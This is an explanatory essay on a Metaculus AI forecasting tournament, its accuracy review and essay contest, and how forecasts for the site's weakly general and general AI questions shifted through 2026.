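Prieto found no trend toward worse scores on longer-range questions, with or without an adjustment for category. But the 95% interval for the effect ran from −0.002 to +0.002 points per day. A loss of 0.002 a day adds up to about 0.7 over a year, as much as the average score, so the data are consistent with both no decline and a steep one. They also covered gaps of only about four months to two years between close and resolution, so they don't test the tournament's longest forecasts.

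Scores did not improve with more forecasts or more forecasters either. This is somewhat at odds with a Metaculus analysis of a larger set of questions, and with the general finding that bigger crowds forecast better. Prieto offered two explanations. Questions that stay open longer gather both more forecasters and more information, so the improvement in the larger analysis may have come from the passage of time rather than the size of the crowd. The tournament questions also had roughly 25 to 100 forecasters each, enough that adding another probably helps little.

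### The largest misses

The worst forecasts in the tournament were about the price of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI. Forecasters predicted how many points on a graphics test (the G3D Mark) the best-value GPU would deliver per dollar. In Metaculus' *What will be the average top price performance (in G3D Mark /$)*, the middle half of the community's distribution for June 2021 ran from 61 to 68, but the result was 40.8. The Metaculus Prediction had a median of 63 and scored −8.07.

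GPU prices had jumped because of pandemic supply problems and demand from cryptocurrency miners. By January 2022 the figure had fallen further, to 23.2, against a median forecast of 69. The question's range started at 40, and the community had given only a 2% chance to anything lower, according to Metaculus. The Community Prediction still had a positive peer score on both dates, so the average individual did even worse. The forecasters had assumed, as chip history would suggest, that a dollar would buy more performance each year, and few of them allowed for a shortage.

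Prieto's categories treat these errors as overestimates of AI progress, but they had more to do with a temporary shortage than with the development of AI. Prieto accepted this point in the comments and said it made the evidence of bias on computing power much weaker. Without the two GPU questions, the mean log score for computing power rises from −0.60 to 0.97.

The misses on object detection are more informative about AI. COCO is a set of photographs in which programs find and label objects, scored from 0 to 100. For June 2021, forecasters expected almost no change, with a median of 57.4 and an interquartile range of only 0.3 points. About a month after the question closed, a new paper beat the record, and the result was 58.7. Prieto noted that the jump was unremarkable given the earlier trend. The forecast for January 2022 had a median of 58.9, and the result was 63.3. The forecast for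 February 2023 was better, with a median of 63.5 and a result of 65.4, because forecasters had to consider two years of progress and spread their probability more widely.

Something similar happened with an index of image-classification results. Early forecasts were close to the eventual figure but drifted down during weeks without a new record. Prieto suspected that people had read too much into a short lull. Researchers often publish in bursts around large conferences, so a few months without a record are weak evidence of a slowdown. On the One Billion Word language-modelling benchmark, the Metaculus Prediction was clustered tightly around a recent record, while the Community Prediction was more spread out. The result was better than both quartiles of the Metaculus Prediction. In this case, giving more weight to forecasters with good track records seems to have made the aggregate more overconfident.

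Some of the largest errors on the economic questions were in forecasts of stock prices. The Community Prediction for IGM, a fund of technology shares, was 476, and the result was about 281 (Metaculus, *What will the price of IGM be, on 2023-02-14, in 2019 USD?*, 2021). Forecasters predicted a market value of $1.84 trillion for Alphabet on the same date, and the result was $1.05 trillion. The company had been worth about $1.46 trillion when the question closed, so the median forecast implied growth of around 12% a year, which Prieto found surprisingly bullish even before the slump of 2022.

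Prieto saw no common cause behind the biggest surprises and did not think they were near misses, in which a paper published the day before would have changed the result. Prieto also wrote that when a forecast was too optimistic, the result was more likely to fall below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. The individual results contradict this, since 14 fell below the 10th percentile and 24 fell between the 10th and the 50th. Still, if the forecasts had been well calibrated, only about a fifth of these results would be expected to fall below the 10th percentile. More than a third did, so forecasters underestimated the chance of very low results.

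### Why the forecasts were not better

Prieto suggested that the questions might have been harder than usual, or that forecasters put less effort or care into them. Both explanations are plausible. A benchmark record can go unchanged for months and then jump when one paper appears, and it is hard to predict which quarter that will happen in. Forecasters could have allowed for this with wider distributions, but on many questions they didn't.

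The leaderboards partly support the idea that engagement was thin. Of the 76 people Metaculus lists for the Deep Learning Round, 25 answered all 26 scored questions and 30 answered just one. Of the 94 listed for the Hill Climbing Round, 20 answered all 24 scored questions. Participation was also lower on questions with longer horizons. The resolved questions due in June 2021 drew between 35 and 100 forecasters each, while those due in late 2022 or February 2023 drew between 26 and 39.

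Crowd size was not linked to accuracy, which suggests that a shortage of forecasters was not the main problem. The amount of thought they gave each question may have mattered more. To win a prize, a forecaster had to answer about 29 questions in roughly two months, including several on technical benchmarks they might not have known. Nobody commented on the COCO question for June 2021 to explain why the record should stand. Paying only the top five may also have encouraged people to gamble on narrow distributions, since cautious forecasters rarely finish first.

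The earlier series offers the closest available comparison for judging whether experts would have done better. Its forecasters scored 1.766 on continuous questions, well above the tournament's 0.701. But they answered only 11 such questions, on different subjects and with different ranges, so the comparison can't show whether the higher score came from expertise or easier questions.

Prieto considered the possibility that the errors ran in this direction because AI was improving surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while research activity, investment and economic effects lagged behind. The results fit this explanation, but Prieto listed several reasons to doubt it. The TOP500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, mostly covers machines that run scientific simulations, and some of the top ones had no GPUs. The number of papers posted over six months may depend more on conference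 deadlines than on growth in the field. Most of the forecasts also came due before, or very soon after, the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

The paper counts deserve a little more weight than Prieto's caveat suggests, because forecasters also overestimated them over longer periods. They expected about 21,100 papers on natural language processing in the two years to February 2023, but researchers posted about 17,200. A conference cycle can't explain much of a shortfall over two years. Prieto thought that forecasters had expected the earlier exponential growth to continue, at least for the 2021 count, which they also overestimated, by 19%. That is a real forecasting error, but the number of papers people write is at most loosely connected to what AI systems can do.

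Prieto also warned that nobody else had thoroughly vetted the results and that the conclusions did not represent Open Philanthropy's view. Mühlbacher caught some errors after publication.

Prieto did not predict that forecasters would keep underestimating benchmark progress. They might have learned from the experience, as Prieto had. In August 2023 Metaculus opened a question on whether its Community Prediction would keep underestimating benchmark progress, and invited people to adjust their other forecasts if the answer looked like yes. *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI, later found that the median forecasts in a survey covering five benchmarks related to AI research were mostly on target. The survey involved different forecasters and benchmarks, so it shows only that underestimating benchmark progress is not inevitable.

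### The questions that remained

In Prieto's count, 42 questions had no unambiguous result. At least one of these, for the third date in the GPU series, has since resolved. The result was 80.1 points per dollar, almost twice the June 2021 figure, which supports the view that the price spike was temporary.

Many of the others were always going to take years. Metaculus kept a number of them open to new forecasts until early 2025, so their final estimates reflect what people knew two years after ChatGPT appeared:

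| Question | Final or latest estimate | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on AI safety, interpretability or explainability, 2021–2026 | 7,121 | December 2026 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning, January 2021 to January 2027 | 35,600 | December 2026 |
| Fastest supercomputer in the June 2030 TOP500 | 49.9 exaFLOPS | May 2030 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning, December 2020 to January 2031 | More than 50,000 | December 2030 |
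| Papers on AI safety, interpretability or explainability, February 2021 to February 2031 | 14,500 | February 2031 |

The estimate in Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published* (2020) implies rapid growth from the 560 such papers that researchers posted in the year to January 2022. The middle half of the forecasts in Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021) ranged from 20 to 114 exaFLOPS, while the fastest supercomputer in November 2022 reached 1.1 exaFLOPS.

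Forecasts on two subjects have outgrown the scales that question writers chose in 2020 and 2021. The median forecast for reinforcement-learning papers by 2031 is above the top of the range, so Metaculus (2020) can show it only as "more than 50,000". The largest training run by February 2023 had used about 31,700 petaFLOPS-days. For the date still open in October 2024, the median forecast in the Metaculus series was 71.9 million, more than 2,000 times as much, with an interquartile range of 7 million to 1.1 billion. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) is scheduled to resolve at the end of 2030.

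Nobody will be able to repeat Prieto's test exactly when these questions resolve, because Metaculus retired the Metaculus Prediction a few months before it closed the long-running questions. A follow-up would have to use the Community Prediction or score forecasts from an earlier date, when people didn't know how fast AI would soon advance.

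## The AI Progress Essay Contest

Metaculus set aside the last $6,500 of the tournament's prize money for "fortified essays", which are arguments about the future built on forecasting questions, with the live forecasts embedded in the text. Metaculus explained in *AI Progress Essay Contest* that a probability alone often leaves out what is driving it and what anyone should do about it. Forecasters sometimes discussed these things in comments, but Metaculus did not reward them for it. This omission matters most for long-range AI questions, where for now readers can only judge the reasoning.

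### Rules and winners

The contest was open from February 8 to April 16, 2022. Metaculus asked for essays of 700 to 2,000 words, allowed up to 3,000, and required each to use at least three forecasts from a list. It posted entries anonymously on its site and encouraged entrants to respond to one another. Quality counted for two-thirds of the judges' rating and relevance for one-third.

Metaculus introduced three judges with portraits in image files named "jack", "owain" and "tamay". Two were probably Owain Evans, one of the tournament's advisers, and Tamay Besiroglu, an AI forecasting researcher. The Dreyfus Prize consisted of five awards ranging from $500 to $2,250. Metaculus named it after Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for criticizing AI researchers' ambitions.

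The contest drew more than 20 essays. Metaculus chose five winning essays by four authors and listed them unranked. Ege Erdil wrote two of them, and the others were by Marius Hobbhahn and two people with the usernames AABoyles and steven0461. Metaculus' *AI safety and timelines*, one of the losing entries, was about what the site's forecasts implied for AGI and for safety research.

The winning essay, by steven0461, outlined a dozen ways the world could reach 2050 without transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. If transformative AI had not arrived by then, the essay's most likely explanation was that it needed far more computing power than expected (21%), followed by a coordinated effort to prevent or delay it (16%) and an earlier catastrophe (14%).

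Under the rules, writers were supposed to draw on the tournament's questions. The other four winning essays relied mainly on different Metaculus questions, about AGI, economic growth and AI milestones, and made little use of the tournament's questions on paper counts and chip prices.

### Erdil's model of growth after AGI

In Metaculus' *Hyperbolic takeoff*, Erdil estimated how quickly AGI would transform the world economy. AGI has no precedent, but Erdil thought the history of economic growth and the current pace of AI investment could narrow the range of estimates. The main assumption is that AGI will be much easier to improve than people, because its owners can give it more processors and it can help redesign itself.

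Let x be the yearly output of AI systems and f the resources that people spend on improving them, both as a share of today's gross world product (GWP). As long as AI research depends on human work, the model is

dx/dt = r f^(1+B)

Once AI can replace the researchers, its own output also goes into improving it:

dx/dt = r (x + f)^(1+B)

Here r sets the pace, and B determines how strongly growth accelerates. With B at zero, growth in the second phase would be exponential. With any positive B, output reaches infinity at a finite date, the "singularity". Real growth would hit physical limits first, so the date is best read as the time by which the economy has changed beyond recognition. If x₀ is the amount going into AI when AGI arrives, the wait is

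t = x₀^(−B) / (B r)

Erdil took B = 0.5 from a model that the researcher David Roodman fitted to the history of GWP. For r, he used rough figures for the AI industry: revenue of $50 billion in 2021 and $60 billion in 2022, and investment of about $100 billion. GWP was about $100 trillion, so investment of 10⁻³ of GWP had produced revenue growth of 10⁻⁴ of GWP, which gives r = 10⁻⁴ / (10⁻³)^1.5, or about 3. If AGI arrived at once and the whole world economy went into improving it, x₀ would be 1 and the wait would be 1 / (0.5 × 3) years, or eight months. GWP would double in the first 70 days.

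Erdil thought this was too fast if AGI arrived in 2022. A rush to buy chips and power would drive up their prices, so the world could devote perhaps only 10–20% of its output to AI. That share would not equal all of today's output until the economy had doubled two or three times, which he expected between 2060 and 2080.

He then replaced the fixed numbers with probability distributions. The median wait was three months, and the middle half of the distribution ran from one month to one year. When he used the Metaculus community's forecast for the size of the economy at AGI instead of his own, the median rose to one year and the middle half ran from four months to three years.

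The three-month figure, which Metaculus quoted when it announced the results, therefore depends on how late AGI comes. Erdil's median was an economy about 90 times its 2022 size when AGI arrives, which would take roughly 130 years if the economy doubled every 20 years. The 52 forecasters on Barnett's question *What will be the real world GDP* had a median of only about $165 trillion for the year of AGI. With that figure and Erdil's other medians, the formula gives about two years instead of three months. On Metaculus' *How many years before (or after) AGI is developed*, 69 forecasters expected the first year of 25% world economic growth to come 3.35 years after AGI.

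The estimate of r is also fragile. One of Erdil's own sources put AI investment in 2021 at $77.5 billion, which would raise r to 4.6 and cut the eight months to about five. A bigger problem is that r describes how investment turned into sales of AI software in 2021, but the model applies it to machines that can do any job.

Erdil also tried a version in which AI takes over research tasks gradually. He had too little data to estimate how fast this would happen, so he simulated a range of plausible speeds. In most runs, the economy grew by 30–70% in the year before the singularity, and people saw AGI coming a year or two ahead. He gave a 95% chance that AGI would have a big effect on growth years before the singularity, but only a 50% chance that gross world product would double over four years before it doubled in one, a test of slow takeoff proposed by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

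None of this can be tested until AGI arrives, but one of the inputs can. In the community's median scenario, OpenAI's GPT models would earn $1 billion from customers over four to five years. By late 2023 OpenAI was earning more than that per year. The effect on Erdil's result isn't obvious, because r also depends on investment in AI, which rose enormously too.

### His case against an early acceleration

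Erdil's other winning essay, *Phase transitions and AGI*, is about when growth will speed up. It starts from the economist Robin Hanson's division of history into foraging, farming and industry, in which world output doubled roughly every 100,000, 1,000 and 10 years respectively. By Hanson's estimates, output doubled 8.9 times in the foraging phase and 7.5 times in the farming phase. It has doubled about 10 times so far in the industrial phase.

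Suppose the chance that a phase ends is the same in every doubling, but nobody knows what that chance is. If the only evidence is the two completed phases and the 10 doublings since, the probability that the industrial phase lasts at least d more doublings is

(26.4 / (26.4 + d))²

where 26.4 is the sum of 8.9, 7.5 and 10. The median is about 11 more doublings, and the chance that the phase ends within two is 14%. Erdil took two doublings to be about 40 years. (Metaculus's summary of the essay has "~20 years", which looks like a slip.)

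To turn odds of 14 to 86 into even odds, the evidence must be about six times as likely if the change is near as if it is not, a ratio called a Bayes factor. Erdil thought progress in AI was far weaker evidence than that, so he rejected the timeline of Bio Anchors, a well-known report that compared AI training with the computation done by brains and evolution. The report gave transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2055.

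Two past phases are very little data, and the answer changes with the statistical assumptions. Erdil also tried a Pareto distribution, which allows for much longer phases. By the same reasoning, it gives a median of about 175 further doublings. He preferred the first version because so much growth is probably physically impossible. That reason is sensible, but it doesn't come from the historical data. With a starting point this weak, a Bayes factor of six doesn't seem like much to require.

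Readers on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, raised similar objections. One argued that history looks more like a single accelerating curve, the hyperbolic growth that Erdil had assumed in his other essay, *Hyperbolic takeoff*. In the comments on *Phase transitions and AGI*, Erdil replied that this model seemed "obviously wrong" to him and that he did not expect growth after AGI to follow it either, which is hard to reconcile with *Hyperbolic takeoff*. Another commenter pointed to estimates that Britain's economy had grown by 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, far faster than in most farming societies. Erdil accepted that this favored a smoother curve and said the picture was less clear than he had thought.

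His forecasts have since changed a lot. According to *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, he later gave a median of 2055–2060 for US growth above 5% a year. That is a lower threshold than a new phase of world growth, but the date falls within the two doublings for which he had found little evidence in 2022.

### Inconsistent forecasts about takeoff

Hobbhahn, who later co-founded the AI safety company Apollo Research, tested the forecasts against one another. In Metaculus' *Will transformative AI come with a bang?*, he called a takeoff fast if less than two years passed between AGI and superintelligence, an AI better than people at practically everything. He then collected the community's medians on related questions:

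| Event | Median forecast, early 2022 |
|---|---|
| AGI, easier definition | 2042 |
| AGI, harder definition | 2057 |
| Time from AGI (easier definition) to superintelligence | 13.5 months on one question, 7.15 on another |
| World growth averages over 6% for ten years | 2081 |
| World output is 30% above every earlier year | 2098 |
| World growth averages over 10% for ten years | 2131 |
| An AI wins a Nobel Prize | 2192 |
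| Large-scale automation | 2224 |

Together, the first three rows imply that superintelligence would arrive in about 2043, some 14 years before an AI met the harder definition of AGI, even though superintelligence is the more difficult achievement. Hobbhahn compared this to predicting that a human would reach Mars before the stratosphere. The economic forecasts implied a much slower takeoff than the answers to the direct questions did.

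He suggested that different people had answered the different questions, or that each person's views were consistent but became inconsistent when combined. Another possibility is that the distributions are wide. A median gap of 13.5 months still leaves up to a 50% chance of a longer gap, possibly of decades, so adding medians can mislead. This could explain part of the 14 years, but hardly the time between AGI in the 2040s and large-scale automation in 2224.

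Hobbhahn concluded that most of the forecasts were mild evidence against a fast takeoff, and that a small change in wording could produce a completely different answer. The second point has held up better, because the forecast dates for AGI soon moved. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, a comparison of forecasts from several groups, gives Metaculus medians of 2028 for weak AGI and 2040 for strong AGI on October 31, 2022, about half a year after the contest closed. In October 2025, Metaculus users still expected rapid progress in AI but fairly flat economic indicators.

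He had also warned that the Nobel question was a poor measure because the prizes lag behind science and follow old rules. In 2024 half of the chemistry prize went to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for AlphaFold, their AI system for predicting the shapes of proteins, but the program itself was not named as a winner.

### Had AI progress surprised the forecasters?

AABoyles started with a tweet by Miles Brundage of OpenAI, who also advised the tournament, about once-difficult challenges on which AI had made great progress. Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?* compares progress on these challenges, and on several goals that AI had not yet reached, with what the community had expected. AABoyles counted an open question as a surprise if its predicted date had moved closer.

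AI progress clearly surprised forecasters in two of nine fields. They had thought AI was 18 months away from beating a professional StarCraft player before DeepMind's AlphaStar did so in January 2019. AI also learned to write code sooner than they predicted. Image generation was "kinda" a surprise, three fields were not, and it was too early to judge the other three.

The three "No" verdicts are weak evidence of good forecasting. Metaculus asked its main question on protein folding only after AlphaFold had made the answer nearly certain. Its question on poker with three or more players expired two years before the breakthrough, with the forecast near the middle of the range. Organizers canceled a contest on Winograd schemas, a test of language understanding. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a list of recent successes naturally includes fields that moved fast.

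AABoyles admitted to having set no threshold for surprise in advance, and noted slow progress on the game Montezuma's Revenge as contrary evidence. The essay concluded only that general AI could surprise forecasters, as specialized systems had, and that people should prepare early. Prieto later found no overall bias in the tournament's own forecasts.

Several of the essay's claims can now be checked. AABoyles thought the community was too pessimistic about AI's ability to write working programs for non-trivial tasks, and was right, since AI systems now write large working programs with little supervision. The forecasts on two questions about school exams implied that AI would advance by about seven grades in three years, which AABoyles called a radical prediction. In March 2023, less than a year after the contest closed, OpenAI reported high scores for GPT-4 on college entrance tests and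 the US bar exam. The community did worse on the 2022 round of CASP, the protein-folding competition. It expected Alphabet, DeepMind's owner, to win again, but DeepMind didn't enter. AABoyles also wondered whether CASP would hold another round, and it did in 2024.

### Later work and later prizes

The essays seem to have had little direct influence on later research, although their authors stayed in the field. *Takeoff speeds report*, a long study of how quickly AI could transform the economy, thanks Erdil and Hobbhahn among more than two dozen people for feedback, but this acknowledgment is not a citation of their essays.

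Erdil later worked at Epoch AI with Besiroglu, who was probably one of the contest's judges. In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast. One of the three mechanisms they identified resembles the feedback in *Hyperbolic takeoff*, because investment can expand an AI workforce, so growth produces more workers, who produce more growth. They also weighed nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, which the short essay had mostly left out. In a later interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *AGI is still 30 years away*, the two still expected a long wait followed by explosive growth.

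Metaculus does not appear to have held another essay contest on AI. It later hosted a $5,000 prize for comments on questions about two possible futures. In one, people get major benefits from AI tools without building AGI. In the other, they develop technology in a decentralized way and prioritize defensive uses. The prize paid for the kind of explanation that forecasters had previously written for free, and comments required less work than a full essay.

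Open Philanthropy, which funded the tournament, offered larger essay prizes in its own AI Worldviews Contest in 2023. One award was $75,000, more than eleven times the whole Dreyfus Prize.

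## The questions on when general AI will arrive

The winners of the essay contest relied mostly on questions from outside the tournament, and the best known of these are about when general AI will arrive. Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (question 3479), asked when someone will announce an AI that passes four fairly modest tests. The username probably belongs to Metaculus co-founder Anthony Aguirre. Seven months later, Metaculus (2020) posted a harder question, *When will the first general AI system be devised* (question 5121).

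casens (2021), in *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be*, added a third question, on the time from weakly general AI to superintelligence. An AI counts as superintelligent here if it can do anything people could do in 2021 at least as well as the best of them. None of the three questions had resolved by the second half of 2026.

### The tests for weakly general AI

Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2023) reproduces the wording of question 3479 as it stood in March 2023. A single system must pass all four tests, which a typical college-educated person could pass easily. The system must also be "unified", meaning that it can, for example, explain its answer to an exam problem or name the objects in a video game. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, one for each test.

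| Criterion | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test "of the type that would win the Loebner Silver Prize" | Probably met by an equivalent test; the prize no longer exists |
| Score at least 90% on "a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge", such as Winogrande | Very probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile of students on the full math section of an SAT from about 2015–2020, using only images of the pages and with "less than ten SAT exams" in the training data | Score met; nobody can check the limit on training data |
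| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms after less than 100 hours of real-time play | No accepted demonstration |

Ethan Mollick, a Wharton School professor who studies AI, counted the first three conditions as met in February 2026. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Mollick credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the game condition unmet.

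This count is a little generous. The Loebner Prize was an annual chatbot contest that offered a silver medal for a program whose typed conversation judges could not tell from a person's. No program won the medal before the contest ended. The criterion requires only a test "of the type", so a similar test should count, but someone has to decide what is similar enough. GPT-3 also seems to fall short of the Winograd criterion, since OpenAI reported that it scored about 78% on Winogrande. Later models do much better.

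A lab could easily show that its model had reached the score in the SAT criterion, but would struggle to show that the model had seen fewer than ten SAT exams. Leading models learn from much of the public web, which contains many old exams, and their developers don't publish full lists of the training data. A strict reader could keep the question open for this reason alone.

Montezuma's Revenge is hard for programs that learn by trial and error because the player has to do many things correctly before earning any points. Specialized programs have explored all 24 rooms, but only after far more than 100 hours of play. Current general models may well do this faster. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels in a test on unfamiliar game-like environments. Those environments are not Atari games, though, and the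 question can't be resolved by an ability that no model has yet demonstrated.

### The tests for general AI

Question 5121 also requires a single unified system, but its tests need only be within the reach of some humans.

| Criterion | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a two-hour "adversarial" Turing test with text, images and audio files, in which judges try hard to unmask the machine | No accepted demonstration |
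| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions and with suitable robotic hardware | No accepted demonstration |
| Average at least 90% on a question-and-answer dataset by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues | Met |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, with the first program it submits | Probably within reach; no accepted result |

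The third criterion used to be harder to meet. Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, also required at least 75% in every subject. The copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, dated March 15, 2026, no longer has this requirement. Metaculus probably had a good reason to drop it. The dataset's answer key contains errors, especially in a few subjects such as virology, so a system could score below 75% in those subjects by giving correct answers.

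Leading models have averaged over 90% on this dataset since about 2024. The APPS criterion is less certain because developers have moved on to harder tests. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on benchmarks of research mathematics, computer use and professional work, but none on APPS. Its only evidence on Turing's imitation game comes from earlier GPT models. The list of areas in which people had tested Astra does not include assembling physical objects.

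A developer can resolve either question without a public demonstration by making a confident and credible statement that its system meets the criteria. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether GPT-6 Astra met the definition, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, also declared that AGI had arrived. Neither specified a test, as AGI Society points out, so their remarks don't resolve the Metaculus questions.

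If people disagree about whether a system qualifies for question 3479, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. A similar committee can resolve question 5121 on its own initiative. The resolution date is when the system and its capabilities first became public, even if the decision comes later, so forecasters can sensibly give some probability to past dates.

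### Seven years of forecasts

Some of the early medians are available only in reports from the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, compared forecasts from 2020, 2022 and 2023. *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* (2022) and *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10* (Leong, 2023) are forum posts about sudden changes in the forecasts. Where the quartiles are known, they appear in parentheses below, and forecasters gave a 50% chance that the AI in question would arrive between those two dates.

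| Forecast made | Weakly general AI | General AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | Not yet asked | The Decoder |
| August 2020 | 2032 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – | *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* |
| Early 2022 | 2042 | 2057 | Hobbhahn |
| October 31, 2022 | 2028 | 2040 | *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* |
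| March 24, 2023 | About mid-2025 | About 2033 | Leong |
| Mid-2023 | – | October 2031 | The Decoder |
| December 21, 2024 | December 2026 (September 2025 – October 2029) | – | Metaculus |
| February 22, 2025 | – | April 2030 (October 2026 – April 2038) | Metaculus |
| June 2025 | February 2027 | July 2033 | Metaculus |
| July 18, 2025 | May 2027 (December 2025 – May 2030) | – | Metaculus |
| August 31, 2025 | April 2027 (January 2026 – June 2030) | – | Metaculus |
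| October 28–30, 2025 | September 2027 (April 2026 – May 2031) | June 2033 (October 2028 – June 2045) | casens; Anthony |
| March 15, 2026 | – | September 2032 | Longterm Wiki |
| June 20, 2026 | June 2028 (November 2026 – March 2032) | February 2033 (March 2029 – June 2041) | Metaculus |
| July–October 2026 | September 2027 (September 2026 – November 2029) | November 2030 (March 2028 – October 2036) | Metaculus |

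The median forecast date for weakly general AI moved about 18 years closer between early 2020 and August of that year. OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in that period, which is the obvious explanation. The median then moved 15 years further away by October 2021. One commenter on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* guessed that forecasters might have been reacting to the lack of any news about GPT-4.

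The six-year drop in that post's title happened in April 2022, about a week after Google presented PaLM, then one of the largest language models. By April 20 the median had reached February 2032, after moving nine months in less than a day. In May DeepMind presented Gato, a single model that could chat, caption images and play Atari games. One forecaster on the question had mainly doubted that anyone would bother to combine language and game playing in one system. Gato changed that expectation, which concerned the question's actual criteria, and the forecaster moved from 2034 to 2026.

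Both medians fell again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Ten days after GPT-4 came out, Leong wrote that weakly general AI was a little over two years away and general AI about ten. By mid-2023 the median for general AI was October 2031, about 26 years earlier than it had been a year before.

After that, the median date for weakly general AI stopped getting closer, staying about 20 to 24 months away in every dated reading from December 2024 to June 2026. In March 2026, Mollick complained that forecasters expected weakly general AI later than they had before ChatGPT, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). The table supports this only roughly, since the medians before ChatGPT and in early 2026 were both around 2028. Still, it is odd that the date had not moved earlier, given how much AI had improved in the meantime.

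A simple model can explain this. Suppose that a system could already pass the missing test, and that each month there is a 3% chance that someone runs the test and Metaculus accepts the result. The chance of still waiting after 23 months is

0.97²³ ≈ 0.50

so the median is always about two years away, however good AI gets. This doesn't prove that forecasters think this way, but it fits both the horizon and the single criterion left on Mollick's list.

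### New wording and new forecasters

Some of these moves may have had little to do with AI. Question 3479 seems to have had a different title at first. In February 2021 *Metaculus Monday 2/8/21* (2021) described it as a question about the "first AGI", and an old web address for the question has a similar phrase. Metaculus had added "weakly" by March 2023. Forecasters who answer the title instead of the criteria would probably give an earlier date for a "weakly general" system, so the new title may have contributed to the drop after 2021. How much it contributed is unknown, because it is unclear when Metaculus changed the title.

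The change to question 5121 made its criteria for general AI easier to meet. That could explain the median forecast moving earlier but not later, as it did between February and June 2025, when it went from April 2030 to July 2033. A slowdown in AI progress doesn't explain that shift well either, because OpenAI and Anthropic both released stronger models in those months.

The mix of forecasters may have mattered more. Question 5121 had 1,499 forecasters in February 2025 and about 1,800 by October. Metaculus weights recent forecasts so heavily that, on a question with 1,700 forecasts, the newest 55 or so carry half the total weight. A few dozen new or returning users with longer timelines could therefore have moved the median by years even if nobody else changed their mind. Separating the two effects would require tracking the same people over time, and nobody has published such an analysis.

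The cause of the most recent fall is also hard to identify. After June 20, 2026, the median forecast for weakly general AI fell by more than nine months, and the one for general AI fell by more than two years. OpenAI released Astra on September 3, but both medians may have fallen before then.

### Do the tests capture general AI?

Critics have long complained that a system could pass these tests without being what most people call AGI. Ryan Carey, commenting on *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction*, warned in 2022 that question 3479 consisted of four nearly solved tasks, and that a system able to do them all could still not automate all human work. People have said similar things about question 5121. A Manifold market, *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, gave a 76% chance that its creator would not feel comfortable calling the winning system AGI. The market depends on one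 person's opinion and had hardly any trading, so it is mainly evidence that the doubt exists.

Question writers can reply that they need something checkable and that no better test was available. AGI Society reviewed proposals from Turing's imitation game to recent agent benchmarks and concluded that no generally accepted empirical test for AGI exists. Asking only for "human-level intelligence" would have postponed the argument over what that means until the question was due to resolve.

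The tests have also turned out to be too strict in some ways. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness, a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society reports that, according to the company, an internal model generated the proof and Astra then formalized and verified it. Such work doesn't count towards a criterion about a 1984 video game or a model car. So the questions can stay open while AI does research that very few people could do, even though they could also resolve Yes for a system that can't do most jobs.

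It is also unclear how closely forecasters follow the criteria. According to Metaculus, 28 people answering a related question gave a median forecast of 39.7% for the share of the US population in work five years after AGI, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. These forecasters evidently have in mind a technology that replaces a large share of workers, which none of the tests requires. They may expect that technology to arrive at around the same time as one that passes the tests, but anyone who quotes the dates should say which tests they refer to.

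### Waiting for one last test

*6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* appeared when the four weak tests all seemed close. More than four years later, one old video game may be keeping the question from resolving. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the question has been resolved "in spirit" since 2020, when OpenAI had GPT-3 and DeepMind had Agent57, a program that played Atari games well. This overstates the case, because these were separate systems and the question requires a single one. The argument is much stronger now that single models handle text, images and games.

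A related Metaculus question, *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), gives a rough idea of what forecasters think about the game itself. It allows less than 30 minutes instead of 100 hours. In August 2025, the median of its 61 forecasters was February 28, 2026, more than a year before the median for weakly general AI. The dates need not conflict, since a specialized program might satisfy the related question, but they suggest that these forecasters did not regard the game as the main obstacle. The lower quartile, March 27, 2025, had already passed, so some of the forecasts were probably out of date.

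Defenders can say that a question about generality needs a demanding combination of tests. If Metaculus dropped an inconvenient test, it would also be unfair to people who had predicted a delay because of that test. Any leading lab could try to settle the matter by running the game and publishing the result, but none has much reason to, since success on a well-known old game would impress few customers.

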